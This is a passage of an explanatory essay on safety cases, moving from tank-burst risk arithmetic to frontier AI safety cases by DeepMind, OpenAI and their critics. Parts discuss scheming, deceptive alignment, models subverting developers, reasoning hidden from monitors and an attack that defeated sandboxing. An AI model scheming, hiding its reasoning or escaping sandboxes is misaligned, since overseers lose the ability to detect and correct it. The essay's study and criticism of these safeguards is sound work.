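| Sub-claim | Worker's risk per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The steel will rarely give way in normal use | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Design certificate, inspection reports, HSE's failure rate |
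| Overfilling will rarely burst the tank | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Tests of the sensor, maintenance records for the relief valve |

The argument is that any burst would come from one of these two causes, and that their risks add up to 9 × 10⁻⁷, just under the limit. The engineers would cite their hazard log and a HAZOP study as evidence that they had not missed another cause.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the sub-claims are enough to support it. The deposit that jammed both the gauge and the sensor defeats the second sub-claim. Without the sensor, the risk from overfilling is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and the top claim is wrong by a factor of fifty. A lorry that could hit the tank would also defeat the case, even if both sub-claims were true, because they would no longer cover every cause of a burst.

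### How confident the assessors can be

Before the overfilling, an engineer might have been 95 per cent sure that the gauge and the sensor would not fail together. By Ord's formula, the 5 per cent chance that this assumption was wrong raises the estimate of the worker's risk to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, more than three times the limit. The engineer would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure of the assumption for the tank to pass.

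Confidence in a safety case also falls as the number of necessary sub-claims grows, even if the assessors are 95 per cent sure of each one, because the argument fails if any of them is false.

| Necessary sub-claims | Chance that all are true, if the doubts are independent | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

The last column applies if no two sub-claims would ever be false together. If all the doubts came from the same possible mistake, confidence would stay at 95 per cent however many sub-claims there were. To be 99 per cent sure of an argument with 20 independent sub-claims, the assessors would need to be 99.95 per cent sure of each.

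This arithmetic can penalise careful authors. A team that sets out 20 precise sub-claims may report less confidence than one that makes two vague ones, even though the more precise case is easier to check. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt improved the case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and his co-authors used, also has a non-numerical goal of looking for defeaters until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

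### Early cases for AI

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI and sketched an example. Its objective was to keep the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in 10 million per year, a hundred times stricter than the extended British line for industrial accidents. The argument was that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause such an event. The evidence would come from capability tests, outside testers and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. Once improvements had used up the safety margin, the developer would have to write a new case.

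The sketch was only an illustration, and it leaves a gap between the evidence and the objective. Tests can show that a model failed at certain tasks, but the sketch does not convert those failures into a yearly probability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a later worked case with a target of 1 in 10,000. Its own list of open defeaters includes the target's lack of a derivation and of a confidence assessment.

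Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances. It cited tests as evidence that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

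Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing this case and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They could not find a definition of "severe harm" or tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether anyone had used the case to decide on the model's release.

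The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm that had not required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage without anyone hiding it.

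### The view from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. AI researchers tend to write a case once a model exists, to justify releasing it, whereas engineers start at the design stage and keep the case up to date until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aerospace system is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. For an AI model, those decisions could include changing the training to limit what it learns about weapons.

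They also criticise the arguments themselves. One published case claimed that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cited evidence for this, but gave no argument for why the evidence was sufficient.

Their own outline has the top goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Its two example events are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and an ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. For each event, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. These controls cover much more of a model's life than a test before release does. But the goal covers any catastrophe, so a complete case would also need a reason to think that no other events could lead to one.

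Feakins and colleagues suggest using ALARP when the possible harm is so large that it seems infinite. But no cost could be grossly disproportionate to reducing an infinite harm, so ALARP would never allow a developer to stop spending.

### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI took up the idea after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases. OpenAI describes this as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

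*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI proposes to review the safety case for a training run. After the case is written, another member of staff looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

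By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to use by staff, and from there to release. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims they will assess:

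- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, clean test results and a clean record of internal use would both be weak evidence, so one defeater could undermine three of the four claims. The blogger welcomes the assessments but complains that the assessors will have less access than employees, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them the same access.

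### Confirmation bias and missing hazards

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system was unsafe. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case, for example, assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer racing competitors has a further reason to conclude that its system is safe.

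Independent challenge can help. The DeepMind review found weaknesses that the company's authors had not resolved, although the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and saw no hazard analysis behind the case. OpenAI's dissenting employee will presumably see more, but works for the company. Written lists of defeaters also help, as long as authors can't drop awkward ones without explanation. *Defeater Cards* recommends that authors record their reason for dismissing each one, so that reviewers can check it.

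Neither remedy deals with a hazard that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues say that safety cases were meant for mature technical systems and lose value when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. They leave open whether the method suits frontier AI. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, similarly complains that OpenAI's guidelines rely too much on listing risks, and that following every guideline would still not produce an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

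Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, make this charge against five company frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, published the essay as the writers' personal view. They found that no company stated how much residual risk it would accept, or planned to estimate the risk from dangers it had missed. Anthropic promised a "compelling case" that no danger outside its tests posed a substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand that danger well enough.

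Collman and colleagues accept that a company's estimate of unknown risks may be a guess, but want the company to publish it so that others can criticise it. They think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligent AI, so a low estimate would not persuade them. Publishing the estimate would still show outsiders how much of the company's confidence depends on assuming it has missed nothing important.

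Incidents can reveal some of the hazards missing from a safety case, if somebody then reopens it. Suppose OpenAI had written a case in June 2026 that relied on *sandboxes*, closed computer environments, to keep its agents isolated. The attack on Hugging Face the following month would have invalidated it. OpenAI now says that sandboxing alone is not enough, and it has added monitoring and cut its research systems off from the internet.

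### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. These opinions are weak evidence that safety cases prevent severe accidents, since few practitioners will ever see one.

British waters have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the 1992 regulations, which is encouraging but inconclusive. Even if safety cases made no difference and such disasters happened once every 20 years on average, there would be about an 18 per cent chance of going 34 years without one. Cullen's inquiry also led to other changes, including a new offshore safety regulator, and their effects are hard to separate from those of safety cases. Comparing similar companies with and without safety cases would be a better test, but it would require enough accidents to show a difference.
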